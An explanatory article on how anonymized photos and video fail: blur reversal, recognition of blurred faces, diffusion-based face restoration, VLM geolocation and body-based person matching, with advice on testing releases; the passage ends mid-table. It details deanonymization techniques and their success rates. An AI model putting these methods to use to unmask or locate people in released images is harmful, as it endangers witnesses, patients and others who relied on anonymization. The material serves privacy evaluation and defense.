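# Can AI Identify People and Places in Anonymized Images?

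## Anonymized images and the ways they can fail

An anonymized image is a photograph or video frame altered before release to hide the identities of the people in it. The term describes the aim, so an image can be called anonymized and still reveal who someone is. Mapping companies, carmakers, newsrooms, hospitals and private individuals all publish such images, most often after blurring faces and licence plates and deleting the file's metadata.

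A publisher might blur every face in a photograph of a shopping street and delete the metadata, meaning the coordinates, timestamp and camera details that a phone saves with each picture. The photograph could still show a woman's long green coat, height, build and slight stoop. She is holding a small boy's hand, and a man on crutches is walking beside them. Behind them, a pharmacy sign shows half a name, the window below it reflects a tram stop across the road, and short shadows put the time near midday. Each of these is an indirect identifier, a detail that names nobody on its own but narrows the candidates when combined with others.

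The anonymity set is the group of people who remain possible matches after an observer has used every available clue. *Privacy Terminology* (Hansen and Tschofenig, 2011), a draft glossary for internet standards, defines a person as anonymous if nobody can single them out within this set. The set's size depends on who is looking. To a stranger, the woman in the green coat could be almost any woman in the city, but the pharmacist may know only one customer who fits.

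### What the usual treatments remove

Hiding a face usually takes two steps. A detector finds the region, and a second program changes the pixels inside it. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta's AI research lab, write each treatment in the same form. Let $X$ be the image and $M$ a mask that equals 1 inside the sensitive region and 0 everywhere else. The released image is then

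$$X \odot (1-M) + T(X) \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $T$ is the treatment. The left-hand term is the one to watch. It holds the coat, the crutches and the pharmacy, and it comes through unchanged whichever $T$ the publisher picks.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This spreads the detail out without necessarily destroying it, and Mahloujifar and colleagues approximately reversed the versions built into standard image software. Pixelation divides the region into blocks and fills each with its average colour, so anything finer than a block disappears. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection for hiding faces, uses 16-pixel blocks by default, which reduces a face 160 pixels square from 25,600 pixels to 100 flat squares. Blackout paints the whole region one solid colour (some papers call this masking, and *Privacy Blur*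 calls it cropping). This leaves nothing of the face to recover, but it also removes expression and gaze.

Synthetic replacement puts a computer-generated face or body where the real one was. How much it hides depends on what the generator receives as input. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, used DeepPrivacy2, which fills in the removed area without receiving its original pixels and so protects about as well as a blackout. Other systems transform the real face or body, and traces of it can survive. *ReGenHuman* (2026), which proposes a full-body method for video, criticizes two earlier full-body tools because they take the original image as input and so cannot guarantee anonymity.

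Metadata removal works on the file and leaves the picture alone. It deletes the recorded coordinates, and the tram stop stays in the window.

All the pixel treatments work only if the detector finds its target, which is far from certain in street scenes. Hukkelås and Lindseth ran a face detector over Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, and it found faces for only 4,456 of the 17,919 people they meant to anonymize, so a face treatment left about three-quarters of them unchanged. They suspect that many of the pedestrians were facing away from the camera.

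The main reason to anonymize only faces, rather than whole bodies, is that altering bodies makes the images much less useful for training software. In the same study, software trained to outline pedestrians was tested on unaltered images. It scored 35.0 after training on the originals, 34.9 after training on images with blurred faces, and 2.1 after training on images with blurred bodies. Using synthetic bodies instead of blurred ones raised the score to 20.3.

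### Recovery, matching and inference

Anonymization can fail in three ways even when it is applied to the right pixels. One is recovery, in which an attacker works out what was hidden. Mahloujifar and colleagues distinguish full reversal, in which the attacker reconstructs the face, from a weaker attack in which the attacker only has to choose among a few options. Each character on a licence plate is one of about three dozen letters and digits, so an attacker can blur samples of each in the same way and see which looks closest. There is no such short list for a face unless the attacker already has a handful of suspects.

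In a matching attack, the attacker compares what is still visible in the anonymized image with a gallery, a collection of images whose subjects or places the attacker already knows. Clothing and tattoos remain visible even after a perfect face replacement, and according to *ReGenHuman*, current body-matching software re-identifies people from such cues. Researchers usually measure this by rank-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the top match in the gallery is the right person. Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, replaced whole bodies with generated ones in randomly chosen clothing colours. On a test with 5,332 gallery images, rank-1 accuracy fell to 16.9%, against a baseline of 62.4%, so the top match was still the right person for about one image in six.

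Photos can also be matched by who took them. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined programs that guess where a photo was taken by learning from, or searching, a store of reference photos. In four of the five standard tests they audited, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from photographers who also had pictures in that store. When they removed this overlap from one test, three specialised programs' accuracy at naming the country fell by 27 to 39 percentage points. Part of the programs' apparent ability to recognize places had come from recognizing photographers. Blurring faces does not remove this kind of link between a sensitive photo and the holiday photos posted from the same account.

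Inference can identify a person or place from clues in the scene, without a second image for comparison. For example, a footballer's face may be blacked out while the club shirt and number remain visible. Mahloujifar and colleagues give this example but exclude it from their study. That is reasonable for a study of blurring, but it means a treatment can pass all their tests and still leave the player identifiable. *Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (2025) scored a range of treatments for privacy and ranked masking or blurring people below methods that obscure the entire frame, partly because masking and blurring leave the surroundings visible. A heavier blur makes a face harder to recover but doesn't hide clues in the surroundings.

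Attacks also differ in what they reveal. Re-identification means linking an anonymized image back to a particular person, as with the footballer. Person matching means deciding whether two images show the same person, usually from body and clothing. For example, software might match the woman in the green coat across frames from two street cameras without revealing her name. Computer-vision papers confusingly call this task "person re-identification", even though a match yields a name only if the gallery image has one attached.

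Geolocation means inferring where an image was taken from what it shows, without location metadata. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players place street scenes on a map. In Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs*, GeoGuessr champion Radu Casapu works out the location of a picture of a country road. A red hip-shaped roof on white walls suggests Spain or Portugal. The trees look like eucalyptus, which points to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts are flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chooses Galicia.

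Attribute inference means working out facts such as age, income or occupation from an image that does not state them. For example, a night-shift rota on a fridge door suggests what somebody in the household does for a living. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) built a test set of such images in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*. The clues in these images do not come from a direct view of a person, so blurring faces would have made little difference.

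### What changed with general models

Casapu's reasoning takes years of practice. Journalists and analysts do similar work called open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material. Until recently, few people could do it well, and each image took time.

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It converts patches of the image into the same kind of numbers it uses for words, then generates an answer using patterns it learned from vast amounts of images and text. One model can read the half-visible pharmacy sign, recognize the style of the tram stop and combine the two clues. This doesn't require a purpose-built tram-stop detector or a user who knows about trams.

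Such general models have overtaken much of the software built specially for the job. When Jiang and colleagues removed the shared photographers from the reference data, two general VLMs, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, moved to first and second place on both of the benchmarks they re-ran. The AI company Anthropic tested several models on 6,000 Flickr photos, without search or other tools, in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Its Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, meaning that half of its guesses fell within 37 km of the true location. The very best GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km, but the comparison is loose because they worked on Street View scenes and could pan around in them.

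Investigators at Bellingcat, an OSINT organisation, tested Anthropic's claim of near-superhuman skill. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online. Several models placed at least 10 of them within a kilometre, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time, and Postma and Ramalho conclude that trustworthy geolocation still needs a human. That is reassuring for anyone worried about automated mistakes, but less so for someone who doesn't want to be found from a photo, because a model can narrow the search from a continent to a district and a human can finish it.

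Median error can also mislead someone deciding whether to publish photos, because it can be large even when a model locates many of them precisely. In Anthropic's test, Kimi K3 had a median error of 385 km but placed 16.7% of the photos within one kilometre of their true locations. At that rate, it would place about 167 of a thousand similar photos within a kilometre. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's controls, and no company can switch it off.

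Anthropic also argues that much of people's protection from being located and identified has come from the price of an analyst's time, more than from secrecy. This seems right, and it matters more than any single score. Street photos always contained the clues, but hardly anyone could afford to have an analyst look for them.

### Four attackers

Whether an image is safe depends on who might try to identify what it shows. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by their side information, capabilities and goal. Its example is a clinic photo showing a patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they can narrow the possible patients to a few, and somebody with the appointment schedule may be able to narrow them to one. Because identification depends heavily on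 side information, it makes sense to sort attackers by the side information they have.

A stranger with a chatbot has the image, a VLM and access to the public web. This person may have no particular interest in the woman in the green coat, but can try a thousand images in an afternoon. The most likely results are geolocation and attribute inference.

A neighbour, former partner or other acquaintance can identify someone in an image without AI by using private knowledge, such as what coat the person wears, that they use crutches or that they collect a prescription on Tuesdays. Blurring the face does little to prevent this. Attackers of this kind are easy to overlook because benchmarks simulate them poorly.

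A company or agency may hold a large gallery of images to compare a photo with, which can let it identify a room that a stranger would not recognize. Cox (2026) reports in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that police can use Raven, a tool formerly called GeoSpy, to work out which Airbnb or Zillow property an interior photo shows.

Publishers can take down an anonymized image but cannot recall the copies, so an attacker could later analyze one with a better model. The anonymization therefore has to withstand tools that do not exist yet. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models with greater general capability inferred private attributes more accurately, so they expected later models to do this even more accurately. The geolocation results of 2026 suggest that their concern was justified.

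Before publishing images, a releaser can run an attack test by trying to identify the people or places in a sample of them. The test simulates an attack by a stranger fairly well, since the releaser and the stranger can use the same chatbot. It simulates an attack by an agency poorly, because the releaser has no comparable gallery of reference images. It also reveals little about whether an acquaintance could recognize the people shown, unless someone who knows them agrees to look. If the test identifies no one and no place, that is evidence only of what the releaser can do with today's tools.

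### Where people release such images

Driving and street datasets are the largest setting for anonymized images. Hukkelås and Lindseth list nuScenes, filmed in Singapore and Boston with faces and plates blurred, and A2D2, filmed in southern Germany with heads and plates blurred. Google Street View also blurs faces and plates. At this scale, nobody inspects every frame. The location is often public, so the concern is more about the people passing through it. Aufschläger and colleagues point out that clothing, accessories and nearby objects can still identify them.

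In news and human-rights footage, by contrast, the clip may show only one witness, the location may need to stay secret, and the viewer may work for a state that has its own gallery of images to match against. *Person De-Identification*, a 2025 review by Khan, Topham and colleagues, cites British police reports that pixelating footage from body-worn cameras can take days. Blurring makes up 29% of the face-hiding methods the review covers, the largest share.

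In clinical video, the identifying feature may be what the recording is meant to show. A physiotherapist studying how a patient walks cannot replace that walk with another, and Hukkelås and Lindseth say gait is one of the cues that keep people recognizable when their faces are hidden. The most likely attacker is someone close by, such as a relative or a staff member who knows the schedule.

Personal posts have a different weakness, because details from many of them can be combined. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests what VLMs can infer about a person from several photos analysed together, including health conditions and psychological traits, and its combined method improved on the accuracy of earlier ones. A single picture with the face cropped out may reveal very little, but forty pictures showing the same kitchen, dog and balcony view can reveal much more, and the person posting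 them probably judged each one separately.

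## Checking whether a hidden face can be recovered

An attack test naturally starts with the treated face. Whether anyone can recover it depends on how much of the original the treatment left in the file and on what the attacker already has, such as a short list of suspects or a large collection of labelled photos.

### What each treatment leaves in the file

In the weighted average behind a Gaussian blur, a pixel at distance $d$ counts in proportion to

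$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(d/\sigma)^{2}\right)$$

so nearby pixels count most, and a larger $\sigma$ spreads the average more widely. Software cuts the weights off at the edge of a square window called the kernel, and studies often report the strength of a blur as the kernel's width in pixels. That number means little without the size of the face. An 81-pixel kernel spans almost a third of a face 256 pixels wide, but only 4% of a face 2,000 pixels wide.

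Pixelation weights every pixel in a block equally.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the difference. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and row B is row A with the two pixels in each pair swapped. The blur replaces each pixel's value with half that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. At the ends of the row, where a neighbour is missing, the blur uses the end pixel's own value instead.

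| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 60, 100, 180 | 60, 20, 180, 100 |
| Blurred | 30, 60, 110, 160 | 50, 70, 120, 120 |
| Pixelated in pairs | 40, 40, 140, 140 | 40, 40, 140, 140 |
| Blacked out | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Blurred row A looks smoother, but its four values are enough to work out the four original pixels. Call those pixels $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Multiplying each blurred value by 4 gives

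$$3a+b=120,\qquad a+2b+c=240,\qquad b+2c+d=440,\qquad c+3d=640$$

The first three equations give $b=120-3a$, $c=5a$ and $d=320-7a$. Substituting these into the last equation gives $960-16a=640$, so $a=20$, $b=60$, $c=100$ and $d=180$. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the row exactly.

Real software rounds the blurred values, which makes recovery harder. If the first blurred value were 31 instead of 30, the same algebra would give 21.75 for the first pixel. That error is small, but such errors grow as the kernel widens, and a wide kernel blurs many quite different faces to almost the same image. An attacker then needs other information to choose among them.

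Pixelation left only two numbers for four unknown pixels. Rows A and B now look identical, so no calculation can tell which was the original. But the pixelated row still shows a dark left half and a bright right half. An attacker who already knew that the original was either row A or a row that is bright on the left could tell that it was row A. Blackout removes this brightness pattern too.

### Calculating the blur backwards

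Mahloujifar and colleagues, whose reversal of standard blurring software came up earlier, did for whole images what the algebra does for four pixels. Their program starts from random pixels, blurs them with the same software and settings as the released image, measures the difference, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. After 5,000 rounds it has an approximate solution to

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert y-G(x)\rVert$$

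where $y$ is the released image and $G$ is the treatment. The attacker in this test knows the exact software and settings. That is a generous assumption, but some datasets come with the code that blurred them.

The researchers considered it unethical to identify real people from anonymized photos, so they measured success on handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates. The table shows the percentage of characters that text-recognition software read correctly before and after reversing the anonymization.

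| Treatment | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Licence plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 47.8 → 79.8 | 56.8 → 84.2 | 35 → 88 |
| Heavier blur | 12.9 → 58.8 | 29.6 → 55.4 | 26 → 60 |
| Pixelation to 16 squares | 23.5 → 23.4 | 25.9 → 25.9 | 24.6 → 24.6 |

The plate figures, which look the most alarming, come from much weaker blurs. The blur radius was a fortieth or a fiftieth of the plate's diagonal, compared with a seventh or a tenth for the digits. The search could not undo pixelation at all, because pixelating an already pixelated image changes nothing. The released image is therefore already a perfect solution to the equation, and nothing moves the search towards the original.

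A pixelated image that resists reversal can still be readable. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of pixelated digits, and it correctly identified 83.5% of the handwritten digits and 55.1% of the house numbers from the same 16 squares. The classifier only had to choose among ten digits, without reconstructing the original image.

The paper also measures how much each treatment reduces the data's usefulness. Image classifiers were trained on versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, with the faces hidden in different ways. Accuracy was 75.9% with the original faces, 75.0% with blur, 75.1% with blackout and 75.4% with each face reduced to a single flat colour. The paper ranks blur as the most useful treatment overall, but it came last in this test. In a harder task, mapping the surface of people's bodies, blur lowered the score by 1.8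 points and blackout by 2.5. For a dataset meant for training software, then, blur is very little more useful than the alternatives, and someone may be able to recover the faces. Blur has a clearer advantage in news photos, where viewers will notice a black square.

### Recognizing a degraded face without restoring it

An attacker may be able to identify a person in a blurred photo without restoring the face. Recognition software trained on clear photos often fails on blurred ones, but an attacker can blur a set of labelled photos in the same way and train new software on them. Researchers call this parrot recognition.

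McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov's *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) was an early demonstration that a neural network can identify people whose faces have been obscured. The researchers used ten greyscale photos of each of 40 people and blurred them with YouTube's face-blurring tool. They trained a small neural network on eight photos of each person and tested it on the other two. The network named the right person 57.75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and the right person was among its top five guesses 85.75% of the time. The researchers could not identify the blurred faces by eye. Pixelation hid identities less effectively than blurring, and the network was right 96% of the time when each face was reduced to about 42 squares.

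These numbers depend heavily on having only 40 candidates. Picking one person out of 40 takes about 5.3 bits of information ($\log_2 40$), or five to six ideal yes-or-no questions. Picking one out of a million takes about 20 bits. False matches also increase with the size of the gallery. Software that wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand will usually accept no wrong person among 40 people, but it will accept about a thousand among a million, and the right person, if present, will be mixed in with them.

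The 57.75% figure is therefore not the chance of finding a blurred stranger in a national database, but real attackers often have a short list of candidates. An employer looking at a blurred photo of a picket line has the staff directory, and a gang looking at a pixelated image of a police raid may know which officers work the district.

McPherson and colleagues also tested photos of 530 celebrities, with each face pixelated to 196 squares. Accuracy was 57.6%, only 18 points below the 75.5% that the same kind of network reached on clear photos. The attacker had a lot of training data, about 115 photos per person. The default software setting described earlier, which turns a 160-pixel face into 100 squares, lies between the 42 and 196 squares tested here. Nobody should assume that this setting is safe, although these results don't prove that it fails.

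Papers describe pixelation settings in two incompatible ways, which makes them easy to misread. McPherson and colleagues give the size of each block in pixels, such as "16 × 16", so larger numbers hide more of the face. Mahloujifar and colleagues use "4 × 4" to mean the number of blocks across the face, so larger numbers hide less. Anyone releasing an image can compare settings by counting the squares left on the face.

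### Restoring the face before recognizing it

The alternative is to restore the treated face to something like a clear photo and run ordinary recognition software on it. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) tested this against 15 treatments in *Fantômas*. For each treatment, they trained a network on pairs of treated and clear faces from 4,500 people, used it to restore the treated faces of 300 other people, and tried to match the results to clear photos of those 300.

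They found 11 of the 15 treatments at least partly reversible. Four of those are less worrying than the rest, because three scramble or overlay the image in ways designed to be undone, and the fourth, Fawkes, makes changes too small for a viewer to notice. The other seven include Gaussian blur (a 29-pixel kernel on 224-pixel faces), pixelation to 256 squares, a black bar over the eyes, and three methods with a formal guarantee of differential privacy. One of those three guarantees concerned images that differ by a single pixel, whereas photos of two different people differ by far more.

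Todt and colleagues describe two processes behind a successful restoration. Inversion undoes the anonymizing operation, as the four-pixel algebra does. Reconstruction fills gaps using regularities in faces, such as the fact that one eye's colour usually matches the other's. The four treatments that resisted restoration either replaced the face with a synthetic one or averaged it with nine similar faces from other people. Identification after restoration never exceeded 15% for these treatments, which is a good result, although guessing among 300 people would succeed only 0.3% of the time.

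Restoring a hidden face before trying to recognize it doesn't always work better than recognizing the obscured face directly. When a bar covered the eyes, software trained on barred faces did better than software given restored faces. Todt and colleagues suggest that incorrectly restored eyes cause more recognition errors than missing eyes. A tester therefore has to try both attacks.

The strongest result against heavy blur comes from *Revelio* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, first version 2025). Its tests used 256-pixel faces blurred with an 81-pixel kernel ($\sigma=12.5$ in the software used), which reduced an ordinary recognizer's accuracy to 0%. Revelio restores such a face with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The model also receives the blurred face at every step, so the result has to fit it. The system restores each face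 50 times, finds the gallery photo closest to each version, and chooses the name that comes up most often.

It correctly identified the person in 93 of the 97 test photos (95.9%). Parrot recognition was correct for 51.5%, and the Fantômas method, retrained for the heavier blur, was correct for 8%.

The figure applies to people who already have many labelled photos available. The test used 97 photos of 50 people, and the gallery held 28,000 photos of 6,084 people. None of the test photos was in the gallery, but it held an average of 19 other photos of each person tested. The diffusion model had also been trained on the gallery, and Zhai and colleagues deliberately exploited the tendency of such models to memorize faces in their training data. Actors, politicians and anyone who has posted for years on a platform that keeps labelled photos are exposed to this attack. Someone with three pictures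 online is less exposed, because identification became less accurate with three to five reference photos per person, though Zhai and colleagues give no figure. On a rougher set of photos, with lower resolution and less consistent poses, accuracy was 70.6%.

The attacker needs to know little about the blur. A separate program estimated the kernel width to within about one pixel on average, and Revelio still worked with errors of up to six pixels. Compressing the blurred photo as a JPEG cut identification from 100% to 0% in a test with a lighter blur, but accuracy went back up to 88.7% after Zhai and colleagues retrained the model on compressed photos.

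The test also included 91 people who were not in the gallery. Revelio correctly treated 92% of their photos as showing outsiders, but it would have given about one in twelve somebody else's name. The restored faces still looked like the originals, though measurements of facial features showed that they were less accurate than those of gallery members. A restored picture can do harm even without a database match, because a cousin or a colleague might recognize the person.

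They advise covering the whole face with a solid block. They argue that a heavier blur would make the attack take more resources to train, but that a model can still learn something from any blurred image that depends on the face.

### When the treatment is itself a learned model

Some newer tools use a neural network instead of blurring, altering the face just enough to defeat recognition while keeping age, expression and image quality. In *GAN-Invert*, Kashyap and Ali (2026) attacked ten of the best-known methods of this kind. They trained a generator on protected and original images and report that it recovered the originals from all ten with high accuracy. They trace the weakness to a shared design principle of changing the image only slightly so that it stays useful. A small change leaves most of the original for a network to work from. They want protection built on information theory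 or cryptography instead.

*HYDRO* (Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the approach. The system alters the face, adds random noise to destroy hidden traces of the original, and then uses a diffusion model to clean up the picture. The researchers report that this reduced the success of reconstruction attacks by 85.7% on average compared with competing methods. They also argue that nobody can calculate the altered face exactly without knowing the random noise. That seems right, but an attacker needs only a good enough likeness. Tools that delete the face before generating a new one leave no such traces. Rosberg and colleagues accept that this protects strongly, but object that it loses the person's expression and gaze.

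### A sharp face may be an invented one

Restoration software produces a face whether or not it is the right one. In the heavy-blur test by Zhai and colleagues, an existing tool called DifFace produced clean, realistic faces, but only 1% matched the right person. The faces were sharp because the tool had learned what sharp faces look like.

anlen and Ivens (2026), in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, ran into this ambiguity when they put a published photo of two blurred children through commercial sharpening tools. A plausible face appeared. They don't claim that it was either child's face, but it suggested an age, a gender and an ethnicity. If that much is right, the set of possible children has shrunk even though the face is wrong.

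Removing a mask goes further towards invention, because the pixels under the mask were never in the photo. A generator can only draw from the faces that fit what is visible:

$$\text{hidden part}\;\sim\;p(\text{hidden part}\mid\text{visible part})$$

When many different chins would fit the same eyes and forehead equally well, the generator produces one of them, with skin texture and matching light. It might get the approximate shape of the jaw right, because parts of a face correlate, but it has no information about a scar in the hidden area.

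To test how closely commercial generators can reconstruct a hidden face, Cooper and Farid (2026) removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and, for 80 of the faces, Grok to complete them. They compared each result with the original using ArcFace, a standard face recognition system that scores similarity from −1 to 1. Two real photos of the same person averaged 0.71, and photos of different people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04. The completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini. On average, the completions resembled the original person much more than a stranger would, but less than a second real photo of that person would.

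For a more realistic test, Cooper and Farid used press photos of 91 US senators wearing medical masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with official portraits. Whether two faces count as a match depends on how strict the system is about letting strangers through:

| Strangers wrongly accepted | Unmasked senators who failed to match their own portrait |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% |
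| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% |

For real pairs of photos, the failure rate stayed below 0.01% even at the strictest setting. The results also varied from run to run, with a hundred ChatGPT attempts to recover one senator's face scoring from 0.29 to 0.54.

Cooper and Farid conclude that nobody should use AI unmasking to identify people. That is clearly right for anyone about to accuse somebody, and an invented face has already led online sleuths to name the wrong man as a masked federal agent in Minnesota. But the same results also show a risk for anyone releasing a photo of a masked person. Even at a threshold of one false match in a million, the AI-unmasked images of almost half the senators still matched their own portraits. The study doesn't show how much of this came from the generated chin and how much from the real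 eyes above it, and the generators may have been trained on many photos of senators. The one-in-a-million threshold is also extrapolated from a curve fitted to a few hundred faces. Still, a mask that leaves the eyes visible is weak protection, even if AI fills in the rest of the face inaccurately.

### Testing a face treatment

Whoever releases anonymized images has the original photos, which no attacker has. They can compare a restored face with the original to test whether it is correct, rather than whether it looks realistic.

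The test subjects should be people who have agreed to take part, or faces from a public research dataset. Each needs several other photos, preferably taken on different days, in a gallery that also contains thousands of other people. The releaser should treat the test photos exactly as the release will, with the same blur relative to the size of the face and the same resizing and compression. Three attacks are worth running:

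- an ordinary face recognizer on the treated photos
- a recognizer retrained on other photos with the same treatment
- a restoration model trained on pairs of treated and original photos, followed by an ordinary recognizer

A releaser who tested only with an ordinary face recognizer would have approved the heavy blur that Revelio broke. A small organization that cannot train its own models should treat blur, coarse pixelation and subtle face alteration as broken, since published attacks exist for all three, and use a solid block instead.

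Testers should also run the same attacks on copies of the photos with the faces blacked out, and use the attacker's score on those copies as the baseline instead of random guessing. When Mahloujifar and colleagues reduced licence plates to a single flat colour, their reading software still got 22% of the characters right, perhaps because it had learned the usual layout of a plate. Hair, ears or a collar at the edge of a face crop could raise a recognizer's score in the same way.

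Video needs a separate test because a moving face lines up differently with the pixelation grid in each frame. In the four-pixel example, rows A and B were identical after pixelation. If the face moves by one pixel relative to the grid, the middle pair averages 80 in row A and 100 in row B, so the second frame distinguishes the two rows. McPherson and colleagues cite earlier work that used such changes to reconstruct pixelated video.

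A small test can also make anonymization look safer than it is. If an attack identifies none of $n$ people, the true identification rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 50 people that is 6%, which could mean 600 identifications in a dataset showing 10,000 people. Several photos of the same person count as one person in $n$.

Any of these results should count as a failure:

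- An attack ranks the right person first, or in the top five, more often than it does with blacked-out faces. The top five matter because an attacker can check five people by hand.
- Somebody who knows a test subject recognizes the restored face, even if the software finds no match.
- The restored faces reliably show the right age, sex or ethnicity, and the people in the photos come from a group small enough for that to single someone out.

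If a restored face is sharp but looks no more like the subject than a stranger does, the anonymization has not failed. The restored face can still harm someone it happens to resemble, but no anonymization method can prevent that, because anyone can ask an image generator to replace a black square with a face.

If a treatment fails, blacking out the face is the simplest replacement and needs much less testing. Whoever releases the file only has to check that the black block covers the entire face in every frame, and that it replaces the pixels in the exported file rather than covering them with a removable layer.

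## Checking whether body and clothing identify a person

A black square over the face of the woman in the green coat leaves her clothes and build visible, and a video also shows how she walks. Person-matching software uses cues like these. Engineers developed it mainly to follow people from one surveillance camera to the next, but anyone planning to publish a dataset can run it on the images first.

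### From a picture to a ranked list

A matching program first converts each picture of a person into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It learns to do this from labelled pictures in sets of three: a picture $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of somebody else. Training reduces the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\alpha\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors and $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. The penalty reaches zero once the stranger's picture is farther from $a$ than $p$ is, by at least the margin. After enough training, pictures of the same person usually end up close together, even for people who weren't in the training data.

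To search for someone, the program compares the vector of the new picture (the query) with every vector in the gallery. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program then sorts the gallery by similarity. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Take a query with the vector (0.8, 0.6):

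| Gallery picture | Vector | Similarity to query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 3 |

If A shows the same woman as the query, the search counts as a success. If a releaser runs four searches and the right person comes first in three, rank-1 accuracy is 75%. Guessing among three people would give 33%, so a rank-1 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people are in the gallery.

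A match links two pictures, so the attacker learns the woman's name only if picture A came with it, as on a company's staff page. The list has a top entry even when she isn't in the gallery. Most benchmarks avoid this problem because they are built so that every person searched for is in the gallery.

### Hiding only the face

*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested how well software could name people in Flickr albums when their heads were hidden. The software had about ten labelled photos of each person and used the body and the scene as well as the head. When the labelled and unlabelled photos could come from the same event, it named 86.4% of people correctly with heads visible and 71.3% with every head blacked out. When the labelled and unlabelled photos came from different days, the figures were 51.1% and 23.9%. Always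 guessing the most common person would have been right less than 2% of the time in either test.

Blacking out a head in only one photo helped less, with accuracy across different days at 35.0%, because the software could link the headless figure to clear photos in the same album. Oh and colleagues concluded that having no labelled photos of themselves from an event protects people better than blacking out their heads in all the photos from it.

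Four years later, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, blurred the faces in five standard person-matching datasets and ran six matching programs on them. Average rank-1 accuracy fell from 66.69% to 65.45%, and retraining the programs on blurred pictures raised it to 66.25%. The researchers welcomed this result because it meant they could blur faces in such datasets and still use them to develop matching software. It also means that blurring faces did little to prevent the programs from matching the people in the pictures. However, the faces were often tiny, so blurring removed little detail, and the face detector missed about a tenth of them in several of the datasets.

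### Replacing the whole person

Because a person's body can identify them, some researchers replace all of it. Hukkelås and Lindseth's *DeepPrivacy2* (2022) did this with Market-1501, a set of pictures of 1,501 pedestrians outside a campus supermarket. Rank-1 accuracy fell from 94.4% to 44.7%, about the same as after masking people out (45.5%). Zwick, Klemp and colleagues' *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization Using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) produced more realistic people with a system called FADM, which adds noise to the original person and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise doesn't completely hide the original, so rank-1 accuracy on the same dataset was higher, at 67.8%.

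Both systems generate each frame separately, so in a video the new person's appearance changes from frame to frame. *ReGenHuman*, from researchers at Stanford, generates a whole clip at once. Separate programs outline each person, draw their joints as a stick figure and estimate how far each part of the scene is from the camera. The system then paints the outlined people grey and puts the stick figures on top:

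$$c=\Pi\odot P+(1-\Pi)\odot\bigl[M\odot g+(1-M)\odot B\bigr]$$

Here $P$ is the stick figure, $\Pi$ marks the pixels it covers, $M$ marks the person's outline, $g$ is grey, and $B$ is the background. One version of the system keeps the original background, and the other replaces it with a depth map, which also removes signs and lettering. A video generator receives $c$ and a written caption of the clip, and fills in new people in the same poses.

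The researchers describe this as a guarantee that none of the person's original pixels can reach the output. That is true as long as the outline covers the whole person, but the caption can still reveal information about them because it describes the original video. When the researchers changed "a young woman" to "an elderly woman" in one caption, the generated person changed too, so a caption that mentions a long green coat could result in a generated person wearing one.

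To test the system, they anonymized 500 video tracks, each following one person, and searched for the same people in an unaltered gallery. The tracks came from CCVID, a dataset of people filmed in two to five different outfits, which Gu, Chang and colleagues built for *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022). Its gallery holds 1,074 tracks, and its test set has 151 people. In the changed-clothes test, a match counts only if the person is wearing different clothes in the gallery track. The researchers also had a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about anonymized clips to measure how much useful content was left.

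| Treatment | Rank-1, standard test | Rank-1, changed clothes | Answers on everyday video | Answers on medical video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-only blur | 100% | 86.6% | −0.8 points | +0.1 points |
| Whole-person pixelation | 100% | 84.8% | −4.6 | −5.3 |
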